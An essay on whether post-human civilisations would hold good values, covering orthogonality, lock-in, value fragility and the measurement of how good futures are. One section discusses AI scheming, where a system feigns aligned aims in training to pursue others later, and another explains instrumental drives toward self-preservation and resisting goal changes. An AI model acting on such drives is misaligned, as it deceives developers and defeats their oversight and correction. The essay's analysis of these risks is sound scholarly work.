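# Whether a post-human civilisation would have good or bad values

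## The question and the terms it needs

A post-human civilisation is one descended from ours whose dominant agents are no longer ordinary humans. They might be enhanced humans, AI systems, or emulated minds, which are copies of human minds made by scanning brains and run as software. What its most powerful members would want, and whether that would be good or bad, is a separate question from whether such a civilisation will ever exist. In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher Danaher asks whether our post-human offspring will have values very different from our own, and argues that people can study this systematically. An agent's values, in this sense, are what it ultimately aims at, not what it does only as a means, so a government that builds roads purely to win elections does not value roads.

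Over a long enough period, the prospect of a posthuman civilisation is hard to dismiss. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorts the possibilities into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau somewhere below the posthuman level, and posthumanity. Repeated collapse would need a mechanism strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. A plateau by choice would need every country and every underground movement to give up research for tens of thousands of years. Neither is impossible, and Bostrom grants that a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might hold a plateau for a long while. But both seem less plausible as the period lengthens, which leaves extinction and posthumanity. Bostrom's bar for "posthuman" is lower than the definition above, since a life expectancy over 500 years would be enough, whoever was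 in charge.

The arrival of successors might mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, which Bostrom does not treat as automatically a disaster. The species could disappear without catastrophe if new forms of intelligent life carried on what people had valued in biological humanity. A sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be a catastrophe even if the species survived. Whether the outcome is a catastrophe may therefore depend much more on the successors' values than on their biology.

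### Why values would matter more than technology

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that, unless research and development effectively cease, someone will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. He compares research effort to sand poured into a large box. Where one pours the sand determines which corner fills first, but with enough sand the whole box fills.

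The conjecture could be false, because some capability might be physically possible and still too difficult to reach with any amount of work. If it holds and research continues, two civilisations that set out along different paths would end up able to do the same things, and a difference in technology could no longer explain why one was wonderful and the other dreadful. Having a capability does not determine whether or how anyone will use it. For related reasons, Bostrom prefers "technological development" to "progress", which implies that things are getting better.

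Besides values, Bostrom mentions the order in which technologies arrive, the legal and cultural setting, and chance, and a civilisation of well-meaning agents could presumably still blunder into a war. But values also gain importance because scarcity currently hides many disagreements about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of wellbeing in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). Some philosophers hold that it consists in good experiences, some that it consists in getting what one wants, and some that it also includes goods such as knowledge and friendship. At present, all of them would offer a poor family much the same help, such as money, schooling and medical care. A civilisation able to design minds from scratch could fill a planet with beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and have no friends. Someone who thinks only experience counts would call that an excellent use of a planet,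 while someone who cares about knowledge and friendship would say that nearly everything of value was missing.

### Sign and size

Asking whether the future will be good mixes up several questions. One is about its sign, meaning whether it is better than having no civilisation at all. Another is about its size, meaning how close it comes to the best that humanity could feasibly have reached. The answers to both depend on the values used to judge the future. An optimist who says that our descendants will be rich, free and glad to be alive can be right about sign, while a critic who replies that they will squander most of what they could have had is right about size.

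Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the sign and size of a future's value on a single scale. Extinction has value 0. They define it as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor, so a world that passes to morally valuable AI systems does not count as extinct. A best feasible future has value 1. It is exceptionally lucky but not perfect, at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

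Every other future gets its number from a choice between gambles. Offer someone a future F for certain, or else a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. At some p the person will be indifferent between the two, and that p is the value of F:

V(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A person would therefore value a future worth 0.5 the same as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call any future worth more than 0.5 a mostly-great future.

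A future F that is worse than extinction has a negative value on this scale. To find that value, we compare certain extinction with a gamble that has probability q of a best feasible future and probability 1 − q of F. If a person is indifferent between the two, V(F) = −q / (1 − q). For example, if a person needs even odds before taking the gamble, F is worth −1. In one of their illustrations, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future a value of −10,000. A person who agreed would turn down the gamble unless the chance of the best outcome were about 99.99 per cent.

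A future with a value near zero falls far short of what was possible, but it may still be wonderful compared with the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with war gone and the natural world restored. As an illustration, they suggest it might be worth 0.8 to someone who thinks value levels off, but only 0.0001 to someone who thinks value keeps growing in proportion to the resources a civilisation puts to good use, because it uses so little of the reachable universe. The first person would refuse to trade it for a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction, while the second would trade it for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Both could still agree that it is a lovely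 place to live.

The method assumes that a person can rank any two prospects, and that the rankings are consistent in the way required by expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Some moral views treat certain outcomes as incomparable, and the method gives no number for those views. The scale also assigns 0 and 1 to the same two outcomes for every moral view, so it doesn't show how much the difference between those outcomes matters on each view.

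Sign and size need to be kept apart because they affect priorities differently. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes for illustration that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, and that the future will be worth 0.1 if it does, where 1 is as good as it could be. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving futures as good as they could be would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. He says the figures are close to his own views, but someone who put the value given survival at 0.9 would get a very different ratio. The calculation also assumes that this value is positive. If it were −0.1, removing the risk of catastrophe would make matters worse, lowering the expected value from −0.08 to −0.10.

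### By whose standard

The same events may be good by one standard and bad by another, as with the settlement of other star systems, another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's cases. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces will count settlement as a gain. For certain environmentalists, and for some people who give priority to preventing suffering, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve.

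Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A realist might say that torturing animals for amusement is wrong, and would still be wrong in a galaxy where every living mind approved of it. Anti-realism is the view that no moral claims are true in this way. An anti-realist can detest that galaxy just as much, but judges it by their own values, or by the values they would hold after careful reflection, and does not claim that the approving minds have overlooked a fact.

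MacAskill suggests that people can usually translate between realist and anti-realist language. Where the realist speaks of the correct moral view, the anti-realist can substitute "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". But the two positions still differ in some of their implications. If realism is true, everyone alive today may be mistaken, and a future that horrifies them could be an excellent one. If anti-realism is true, two people who reach different views after reflection can disagree about the value of the same future without either having made an error.

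Forecasting values differs from judging them. *Future of Values. Some reflections*, a blog post on Danaher's article, notes that he separates a descriptive study, which only tries to find out how human values will change, from a normative one. A forecast that our descendants will stop caring about privacy is descriptive, but calling that change a loss requires a standard for judging values. The distinction also came up in the discussion under *Predicting what future people value*, a short introduction to the subject, where a reader suggested that an anti-realist who forecasts the values of wiser descendants is doing much the same thing as a realist doing moral philosophy. The post's author replied that values may not evolve towards anything wiser, and that anyone with long-term goals would want to know that, whatever their view of moral realism.

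### Five pictures of the far future

How much anyone can forecast depends on what determines the outcome. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) sets out five pictures of what could happen to intelligent life over millions or trillions of years.

| Picture | What happens | What one could say today about far-future values |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | Humanity will leave none |
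| Maximal reproduction | Darwinian pressure spreads life through the stars and drives it towards reproductive fitness | They will favour whatever reproduces best |
| Convergence through reflection | Moral reflection reliably leads to one "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | They will agree, on whatever reflection supports |
| Permanent unpredictability | At no point can anyone foretell the next thousand years of choices | Nothing, now or later |
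| Stabilisation | Societies can hold many of their features fixed for millions or trillions of years, in many possible shapes | Little now, and a great deal once a shape has set |

If extinction, maximal reproduction or convergence is the right picture, present conditions already more or less determine the outcome, but that doesn't mean anyone knows what it is. Under maximal reproduction, a biologist today could predict in outline that far-future agents will act in whatever way leaves the most copies. Under convergence, people today can predict that their descendants will agree, but they can predict what their descendants will agree on only as far as they can do the reflecting themselves.

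The distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, though we can predict that she will have arrived after five. Maximal reproduction and convergence are similar, in that the end state is fixed but the route to it is unclear. Predictable values need not be good. A civilisation devoted to the happiness of all creatures and one devoted to copying itself might be about equally predictable, yet most people would place them very far apart on the scale.

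*Predicting what future people value* rejects the sceptical view that there is nothing to investigate because our descendants will have either values much like ours or values that nobody can foresee. It argues that values have changed a good deal through history, and that there is no reason to think the present generation so special that the change will stop with us. To show that some foresight is possible, it cites work on how competition might favour some values over others. When a reader asked what the field had achieved, the author claimed only "quite important considerations", not successful predictions. That is enough to answer the charge that nothing can be said about future values, but it does not justify confident forecasts.

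A population's memetic state is the stock of ideas, norms and values that it holds and passes on by teaching, imitation or design. So far memetic states have kept shifting, often for reasons that nobody planned. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism to spread, and so changed what much of Europe believed and taught its children. Forethought argues that memetic states might stabilise with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A government with AGI could staff its army, police and civil service entirely with AI systems, and would no longer depend on each new generation of officials to share its founders' aims. Forethought concludes that such institutions could pursue any of a wide variety of values for at least millions of years. That would make value lock-in possible. Value lock-in is an event after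 which the powerful hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to move outside that set.

This is a claim about feasibility. Forethought discusses only briefly whether anyone would want to build such institutions, and it grants that a world where stabilisation is possible might still tend strongly towards one of the other pictures. It considers permanent unpredictability unlikely in practice, but accepts that there is a reasonable case for extinction, maximal reproduction or convergence as the probable end. How many kinds of stable future are possible depends partly on whether greater intelligence limits the goals a mind can have. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.

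## Whether intelligence limits the goals a civilisation can have

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so our successors could be far more intelligent than we are and still spend a galaxy on something pointless or cruel. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, each point on the graph represents a possible agent.

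Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent's final goals are its values. An agent that uses superb planning to count the grains of sand on a beach is highly intelligent in this sense, even if the project looks foolish.

The thesis matters most for artificial minds. Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, so they are close together in that space. An intelligent alien would be further away, but evolution would presumably have shaped it too, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, its offspring or its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Emulated minds and enhanced humans would at least start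 from human goals.

### Goals that intelligence does rule out

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, grants that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent might start at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. Some goals are also too complex to use. An agent that needed five planets' worth of material to write its goal down, or twenty years to check what the goal was, could not function on any reasonable timescale. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals" provided the goals are not unmanageably complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

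An intelligent agent can have an incoherent goal, even one it has no hope of achieving. For example, it could set out to disprove a basic law of logic. It would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent. Armstrong remarks that mathematicians have occasionally attempted this.

These exceptions give little reason for optimism, because they don't rule out cruel or trivial goals. The goal "make as many paperclips as possible", for example, is short and doesn't mention intelligence, so it falls under none of them.

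### Whether moral belief motivates

The thesis draws some support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Suppose two people learn that a dam is about to burst. One wants to save the village below it, and the other wants to loot the village once everyone has fled. Better information about the timing would help both of them, but it would not make the looter want to save the village. If Hume was right about motivation in general, greater intelligence would improve an agent's beliefs and plans without giving it new ultimate aims.

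Many philosophers reject Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. They think that someone who really grasps that torture is wrong thereby has some motive not to torture. If so, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the moral truth and be moved by it. Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, could still be true. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral motive. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or its mind might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

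Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a richer sense of rationality, using a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He will choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a brilliant planner who books all his operations for Tuesdays.

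The narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend and compatible with quite strong forms of moral realism. A realist can believe that every fully rational agent sees what is right and does it, and still accept the orthogonality thesis, because a brilliant planner might not be fully rational. To be optimistic, the realist must also assume that moral insight comes with planning skill. Human history offers little support for that assumption. Armstrong lists great scientists who were humanitarian (Darwin), vindictive (Newton) or much worse, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. These are a few hand-picked examples, and Armstrong treats them only as a hint.

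Some philosophers have tried to derive morality from agency. Alan Gewirth argued that an agent contradicts itself if it does not respect the freedom and well-being of other agents, because it cannot act without claiming those things for itself. Even if this argument works, it motivates only agents that care about being consistent. Bostrom makes a related point about inconsistent beliefs. A bookmaker could in theory exploit them to take an agent's money, but an agent that expects never to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to correct them.

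### Swapping the goal and keeping the skill

Armstrong's own case for the thesis is constructive, in that he tries to show how one could assemble an intelligent agent around an arbitrary goal. The simplest design is a planner that works out what each available action would lead to and picks the action with the best expected result:

chosen action = the a for which Σ P(s | a) × G(s) is largest

Here P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, G(s) is that outcome's score under the goal, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Intelligence helps an agent estimate P well and find good candidates for a. Only G depends on the goal, so a programmer could replace a G that scores human happiness with one that scores paperclips without changing the rest of the system.

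Few real minds have such a tidy layout, so Armstrong looks for an argument that doesn't depend on it. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that does about as well as any agent could at earning whatever reward its designer specifies. No real computer could run AIXI, but suppose an agent with comparable powers and some goal G tried to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue G effectively. Anyone who thinks no such machine is possible has to hold that this designer would fail, and that a strongly motivated human society would fail even with a million years to work on it. They also have to hold that a wealthy society bent on achieving G could not do so itself, since an organised society is also a system that pursues goals. This last implication bears most directly on civilisations, and it is hard to believe given what organised human beings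 have been willing to devote themselves to.

Armstrong adds an argument about superhuman intelligence, based on Oracles. An Oracle is a superintelligent system that does nothing except answer questions accurately, including questions about a plan's likely consequences. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask the Oracle what would happen under each plan it was considering and choose the plan that best served G. Together, the two systems would pursue G with superhuman foresight. A critic who rejects this argument must say that nobody could build an Oracle, even though any superintelligence would need the same ability to foresee consequences.

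Armstrong points out that the designers of superintelligent minds would often be trying to prevent the convergence on one morality that some people expect. A designer with immoral goals who suspected that intelligence brings morality would do everything possible to block the effect, and convergence would require every such designer to fail. Designers may often miss their targets, but accidents and faulty engineering would more naturally produce many different goals than a single shared one.

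Armstrong claims only to have made the orthogonality thesis more likely for AI systems that people could build, not to have proved it. His AIXI argument also deals with measurable goals, and paperclips are easier to measure than human flourishing. So the argument may establish least about the goals that most people would want a successor to have.

### Intelligence that questions its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for intelligence as Bostrom defines it, but object that people who fear superintelligence also rely on a broader notion of intelligence. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To endanger humanity, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, that its opponent has a psychology, and that someone might switch it off. Müller and Cannon regard the ability to think beyond the given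 task as a mark of general intelligence. People apply this ability to their goals as well as their methods. An adult playing chess with a small child may reflect that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go-playing system. On the usual account of the danger, the system can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think this limit on its understanding is arbitrary.

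One reply is that "work out" covers both understanding a claim and acting on it, which are different abilities. A superintelligent Go player could presumably understand the sentence "some things are more important than winning at Go", explain why humans believe it, and predict which humans will act on it, but still not change its own behaviour. To demote a goal, an agent needs something to weigh it against, and if it cares only about winning at Go, every consideration it weighs will be about Go. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply. They regard the view that a goal can be assessed only in light of another goal as a form of relativism, which those who warn of AI risk have neither stated openly nor defended. They also point out that humans do reflect on their goals, revise them, and act on the revisions.

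However, humans may be unusually likely to change their goals through reflection. Bostrom observes that people often do not know exactly what their goals are, that some of their goals conflict, and that some are about their own goals, like the wish to become more compassionate. All of these give people reasons to revise their goals. A mind with one clear goal might reflect at length and find nothing to change. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore strong for emulated minds and enhanced humans, but weak for a machine with a single explicit objective. AI systems that learn from human writing could fall somewhere between, since that writing expresses many conflicting aims.

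Reflection would not guarantee an outcome we would welcome. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and they think a superintelligent being might accept them. A separate question is whether different human groups would reach the same values by reflecting.

### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could exist. Bostrom adds that it does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI overstate the danger by moving from the claim that hostile goals are possible to the much stronger claim that they are likely.

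People often argue that, without special information, we should expect a civilisation to have a goal that ignores human welfare, because vastly more goals ignore it than respect it. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give each possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any.

If we know only that a future civilisation has one ultimate aim, the probability we assign to that aim being the welfare of sentient beings depends on how we divide up the possible aims.

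| How we divide the possible aims | Number of kinds | Probability of "welfare" |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare; anything else | 2 | 1/2 |
| Welfare; knowledge; the civilisation's own survival; the quantity of some object | 4 | 1/4 |
| The same, with "some object" split into 97 objects (paperclips, staples, grains of sand and so on) | 100 | 1/100 |
| The same as the four-way division, with "welfare" split into 300 varieties by whose welfare counts and what it consists in | 303 | 300/303, or about 99% |

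*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a blog post of May 2026, argues that picking an AI system's goals "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process that produces them. It illustrates this with an old geometry puzzle. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a chord, a straight line across the circle, at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

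A reader objected that nearly every sensible way of dividing up goals makes friendly ones rare, and that making them common requires building in a lot of very specific information. The 99 per cent row in the table is indeed contrived. The post's author replied that this is itself a counting argument, about ways of counting. The author argued that only a vanishing fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to create a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author still allowed that counting gives some evidence, which weakens the further the count is from how people actually train AI systems. That seems about right. If friendly goals are a small share of the possibilities, that is a reason for concern when nothing selects for them, but it is little evidence of what a strong selection process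 would produce.

### The dispute over trained networks

The debate has been sharpest over scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can later pursue others. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, argues that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, because behaving well during training would help it achieve almost any long-term goal, whereas a system that earns high reward without scheming needs a more specific goal. He concludes that, in some sense, more of the systems that earn high reward are schemers, and that other things equal we should give substantial weight to the possibility of scheming.

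Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. By the same logic, neural networks should memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, because far more of the functions that fit the examples are wrong elsewhere than right. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is about 430 million digits long. The network was trained on 992 pairs. The number of assignments that get all 992 right is also about 430 million digits long, and almost all of them are useless on new problems. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

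Neural networks can learn solutions that fit their training examples but fail on new data. These bad solutions are often close to good ones, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new data. Those networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored under 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing gives 50. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the same examples scored 98.5 per cent on new ones.

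They also dispute the assumption, which the swapping argument relies on, that a mind has a separate slot for its goal. They argue that keeping general-purpose planning separate from any particular goal is inefficient, and that training tends to produce specialised habits instead. Even a visible "objective" inside a system may not be what the system pursues. They imagine a hospital planner that prompts a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a lawsuit. A harder search might produce a plan to clean the operating theatre forever and never operate, but it would not produce a plot to blackmail the management. This is a good reason to doubt that trained systems will resemble the planner in the formula, though someone might still be able to build such a planner on purpose.

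Several readers replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, defended a version that counts settings of the network's internal numbers. A simple rule fixes only some of those numbers and leaves the rest free to vary, so many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one. This count correctly predicts that networks generalise. A sceptical reader asked what the counting added if simplicity decided the matter. Another reply seems more damaging to the parody. A network that has only memorised its examples can be caught by testing it on new ones, but a capable schemer would answer those correctly too, for as long as it thought that useful.

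Carlsmith distinguishes between arguing from ignorance about which goals training favours and having evidence that training disfavours schemers, and says the second claim is worth arguing for directly. Belrose and Pope claim to have such evidence but describe it only briefly. This is weak support for their confident estimate that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their objection does succeed, though, against the crude count over all possible behaviours.

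### Three partial guides to an agent's goals

If counting does not settle what successors will want, we have to look at where their goals come from. Bostrom suggests three guides, the most direct of which is design. If builders can give a system the goal they intend, we can predict its aims before it exists from who will build it and what they want. Armstrong adds the familiar warning that programmers may install exactly the goal they wrote down and only later discover that it was not the one they wanted.

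The motives of the person scanned are a guide to the goals of an emulated mind, since a faithful copy of a human brain might keep those motives, perhaps even after enhancement has made it superintelligent. Bostrom cautions that scanning the brain, running the copy or enhancing it could each corrupt the original values.

Some of an agent's aims can be predicted without knowing its final goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. An agent has a reason to preserve itself because it can do more to achieve its goals if it continues to exist. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because a future self that wanted something else would stop working towards the present ones. Greater intelligence,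 better technology and more resources would also help it achieve its goals.

An agent with modest goals may still use a lot of resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use more resources to check that it has made exactly 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using resources, it has no reason to stop. An agent that cared only about its home planet might likewise gather material from other galaxies to build defences for it.

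There are exceptions to all of this. An agent might change its final goals so that others can trust its promises, or because it wants to become more compassionate. It may even have reason to delete a goal if storing it takes more resources than the goal will ever justify. Expansion may not benefit an agent that has no easy way to gather resources, or whose rivals have already taken what was within reach. Bostrom concedes that strategy among several superintelligent agents complicates the analysis in ways nobody fully understands.

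Instrumental convergence concerns means, so it leaves largely open whether a civilisation's values would be good. A civilisation devoted to happiness and one devoted to counting sand would both have reason to spread through the galaxy, and an observer who saw only the spreading could not tell them apart. Cooperation is also ambiguous evidence of good values, because Bostrom warns that an agent may treat people well because doing so currently serves its goal, and stop as soon as its situation changes.

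### What training does to a goal

AI systems are designed mostly through training, so their likely goals are partly an empirical question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could refute.

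A small experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), which a reader raised in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, provides evidence for both sides. The researchers trained a system to play a video game by rewarding it for collecting a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Its behaviour in training could not reveal the difference, because both goals led to the same place. But when the researchers put the coin in random positions in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the system learned the intended goal, even though countless bizarre rules would also have fitted the new examples.

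A program that plays one game has goals only in a limited sense and is too simple to scheme, so the result is weak evidence about anything like a successor to humanity. It does show that training can change a goal with little effort. The remedy worked because the researchers knew which feature of the levels to vary. If designers do not know which feature to vary, a system may end up with a goal that matches theirs in every case they tried but differs in other cases.

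## How much is lost when values are slightly wrong

If a successor's values were slightly wrong, very little of value might be lost, or nearly all of it. Yudkowsky (2009) takes the pessimistic view in *Value is Fragile*, claiming that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards people use to revise them. He argues that human value has many components and warns that "a single blow and all value shatters", since losing just one of certain components would be enough to remove almost all worth.

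Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. Suppose a mind shared every human value except a dislike of repetition. It might find the best experience it could and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had found the perfect lover when no lover existed. A mind without consciousness might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

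Yudkowsky thinks the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of our evolution, and that most possible minds would lack it. He argues that an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition, because exploring is useful only up to a point. A diner who wants nothing except good meals will try a number of restaurants and then eat at the best one forever.

If the future goes well, Yudkowsky expects it to contain strange beings whose pleasures and projects we could not understand. His *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just those few. So a few values may be essential while changes to many others do much less harm, and successors with no sense of humour and no families could still have a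 future worth having.

### Small differences and extreme optimisation

Yudkowsky's examples remove a component of value completely, which is a large error. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith 2024) considers the broader claim that even slightly different values lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimisation. For example, someone who wants to raise average wellbeing and someone who wants to raise total wellbeing would both cure diseases today. If each could populate a galaxy, the first might create a small number of ecstatic beings and the second an enormous number of moderately happy ones.

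Carlsmith thinks the standard example of a paperclip-making AI biases the discussion. Paperclips are so far from anything humans want that even weak optimisation for them produces little we value. He suggests imagining a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. He regards it as an open question how hard such a system would have to optimise before its behaviour became alarming.

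Some pairs of values do not conflict. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a universe run by a paperclip maximiser. People who care only about preventing suffering could accept a universe of paperclips or rocks. An agent with even a little concern for what others want might also leave them a great deal, especially if its own wants take few resources to satisfy. Carlsmith adds, as a hazy impression, that he would not be surprised if the futures other humans would choose after reflection were pretty great by his own standards. The fragility argument is therefore strongest for agents that optimise hard, always want more, and care nothing for anyone else's values.

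### A utopia with a hidden flaw

A future might also lose most of its potential value without anyone pursuing a strange goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even their common-sense utopia, a world of a hundred billion happy and free people, could make serious moral errors that its members would never notice. This is their reply to a view they call easygoing liberalism, which holds that freedom and material abundance are basically enough for a mostly-great future.

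Common-sense utopia could have the wrong number of people. Suppose it has 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and the same resources could have supported ten trillion people at 10 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better (10¹⁴ against 10¹³), so common-sense utopia loses 90 per cent of the value it could have had. On a critical-level view, each life counts for its wellbeing minus some threshold, so lives below the threshold make a population worse. With a threshold of 20, common-sense utopia scores 8 × 10¹² and the larger population scores −10¹⁴, which is worse than having nobody. People in either society would be glad to be alive, and could not tell from their daily lives that the population size was a mistake.

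Digital minds may one day vastly outnumber biological people. If humans own them as they own software now, the minds might be content and still have far worse lives than they could have had. Owning a being with moral status might also be wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its work. But giving digital minds full rights is also risky, because they could multiply faster than humans and soon hold most of the votes. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might regard that as a nearly total loss.

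A society that settled on the wrong account of wellbeing could also fill its planets with lives that lack whatever really matters. The settlement of space is another danger, since the first settlers may take nearly all the resources that will ever be available. If the rule is first come, first served, a few people willing and able to grab star systems might own most of them. If everyone alive gets an equal share and has little chance to trade, much of the total may go to people who waste it or use it to do harm. A society could also use up its resources too early if it discounts the future. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, a happy life a thousand years away counts for about one four-hundred-millionth as much as a happy life today.

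Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim to know the right answer in any of these cases. They argue that often no option would turn out well on most reasonable moral views. They also argue that grave, unnoticed flaws have been normal throughout history. Since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and rigid social ranks, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame the historical wrongs on prevailing beliefs rather than scarcity, which matters because abundance would end scarcity without correcting those beliefs. Their explanation is debatable for slavery, which was also a source of cheap labour, and a society with machines to do the work would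 be less tempted by it.

A committed liberal could dismiss some of the supposed errors. If what matters is that the people who exist can live as they choose, then neither a small population nor an empty galaxy is a failing. An error about digital minds is harder to dismiss. A rule that people may do anything that harms nobody else requires a decision about who counts, and a society could wrongly exclude digital minds while believing that it harmed nobody. That would be a catastrophe by liberal standards too, so freedom and abundance are enough only if people have already decided correctly who counts.

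### Multiplying and adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, which would explain how one flaw could do so much damage. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

In their toy model, there are N factors. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and

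V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

The factors are independent, so the mean of their product, V, is the product of their means, (1/2)^N. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. The table compares this with a model that calculates value by averaging the same five factors instead of multiplying them.

| | Five factors multiplied | Five factors averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean future | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Where the top quarter of futures begins | 0.034 | 0.59 |
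| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Share of futures worth more than half the 99.99th percentile | 0.6% | 62% |

In this model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, although their general definition uses the 99.99th. Under that general definition, mostly-great futures are about a hundred times more common when the factors add than when they multiply.

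Some goods clearly multiply. The total happiness in a world is the number of people times their average happiness, so a larger population does not help if nobody is conscious. Other goods seem to add up. A civilisation with superb music and no sport still has the value of the music. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a flawed future to a person whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. That is plausible for severe depression, but many people cope with one serious misfortune and have excellent lives.

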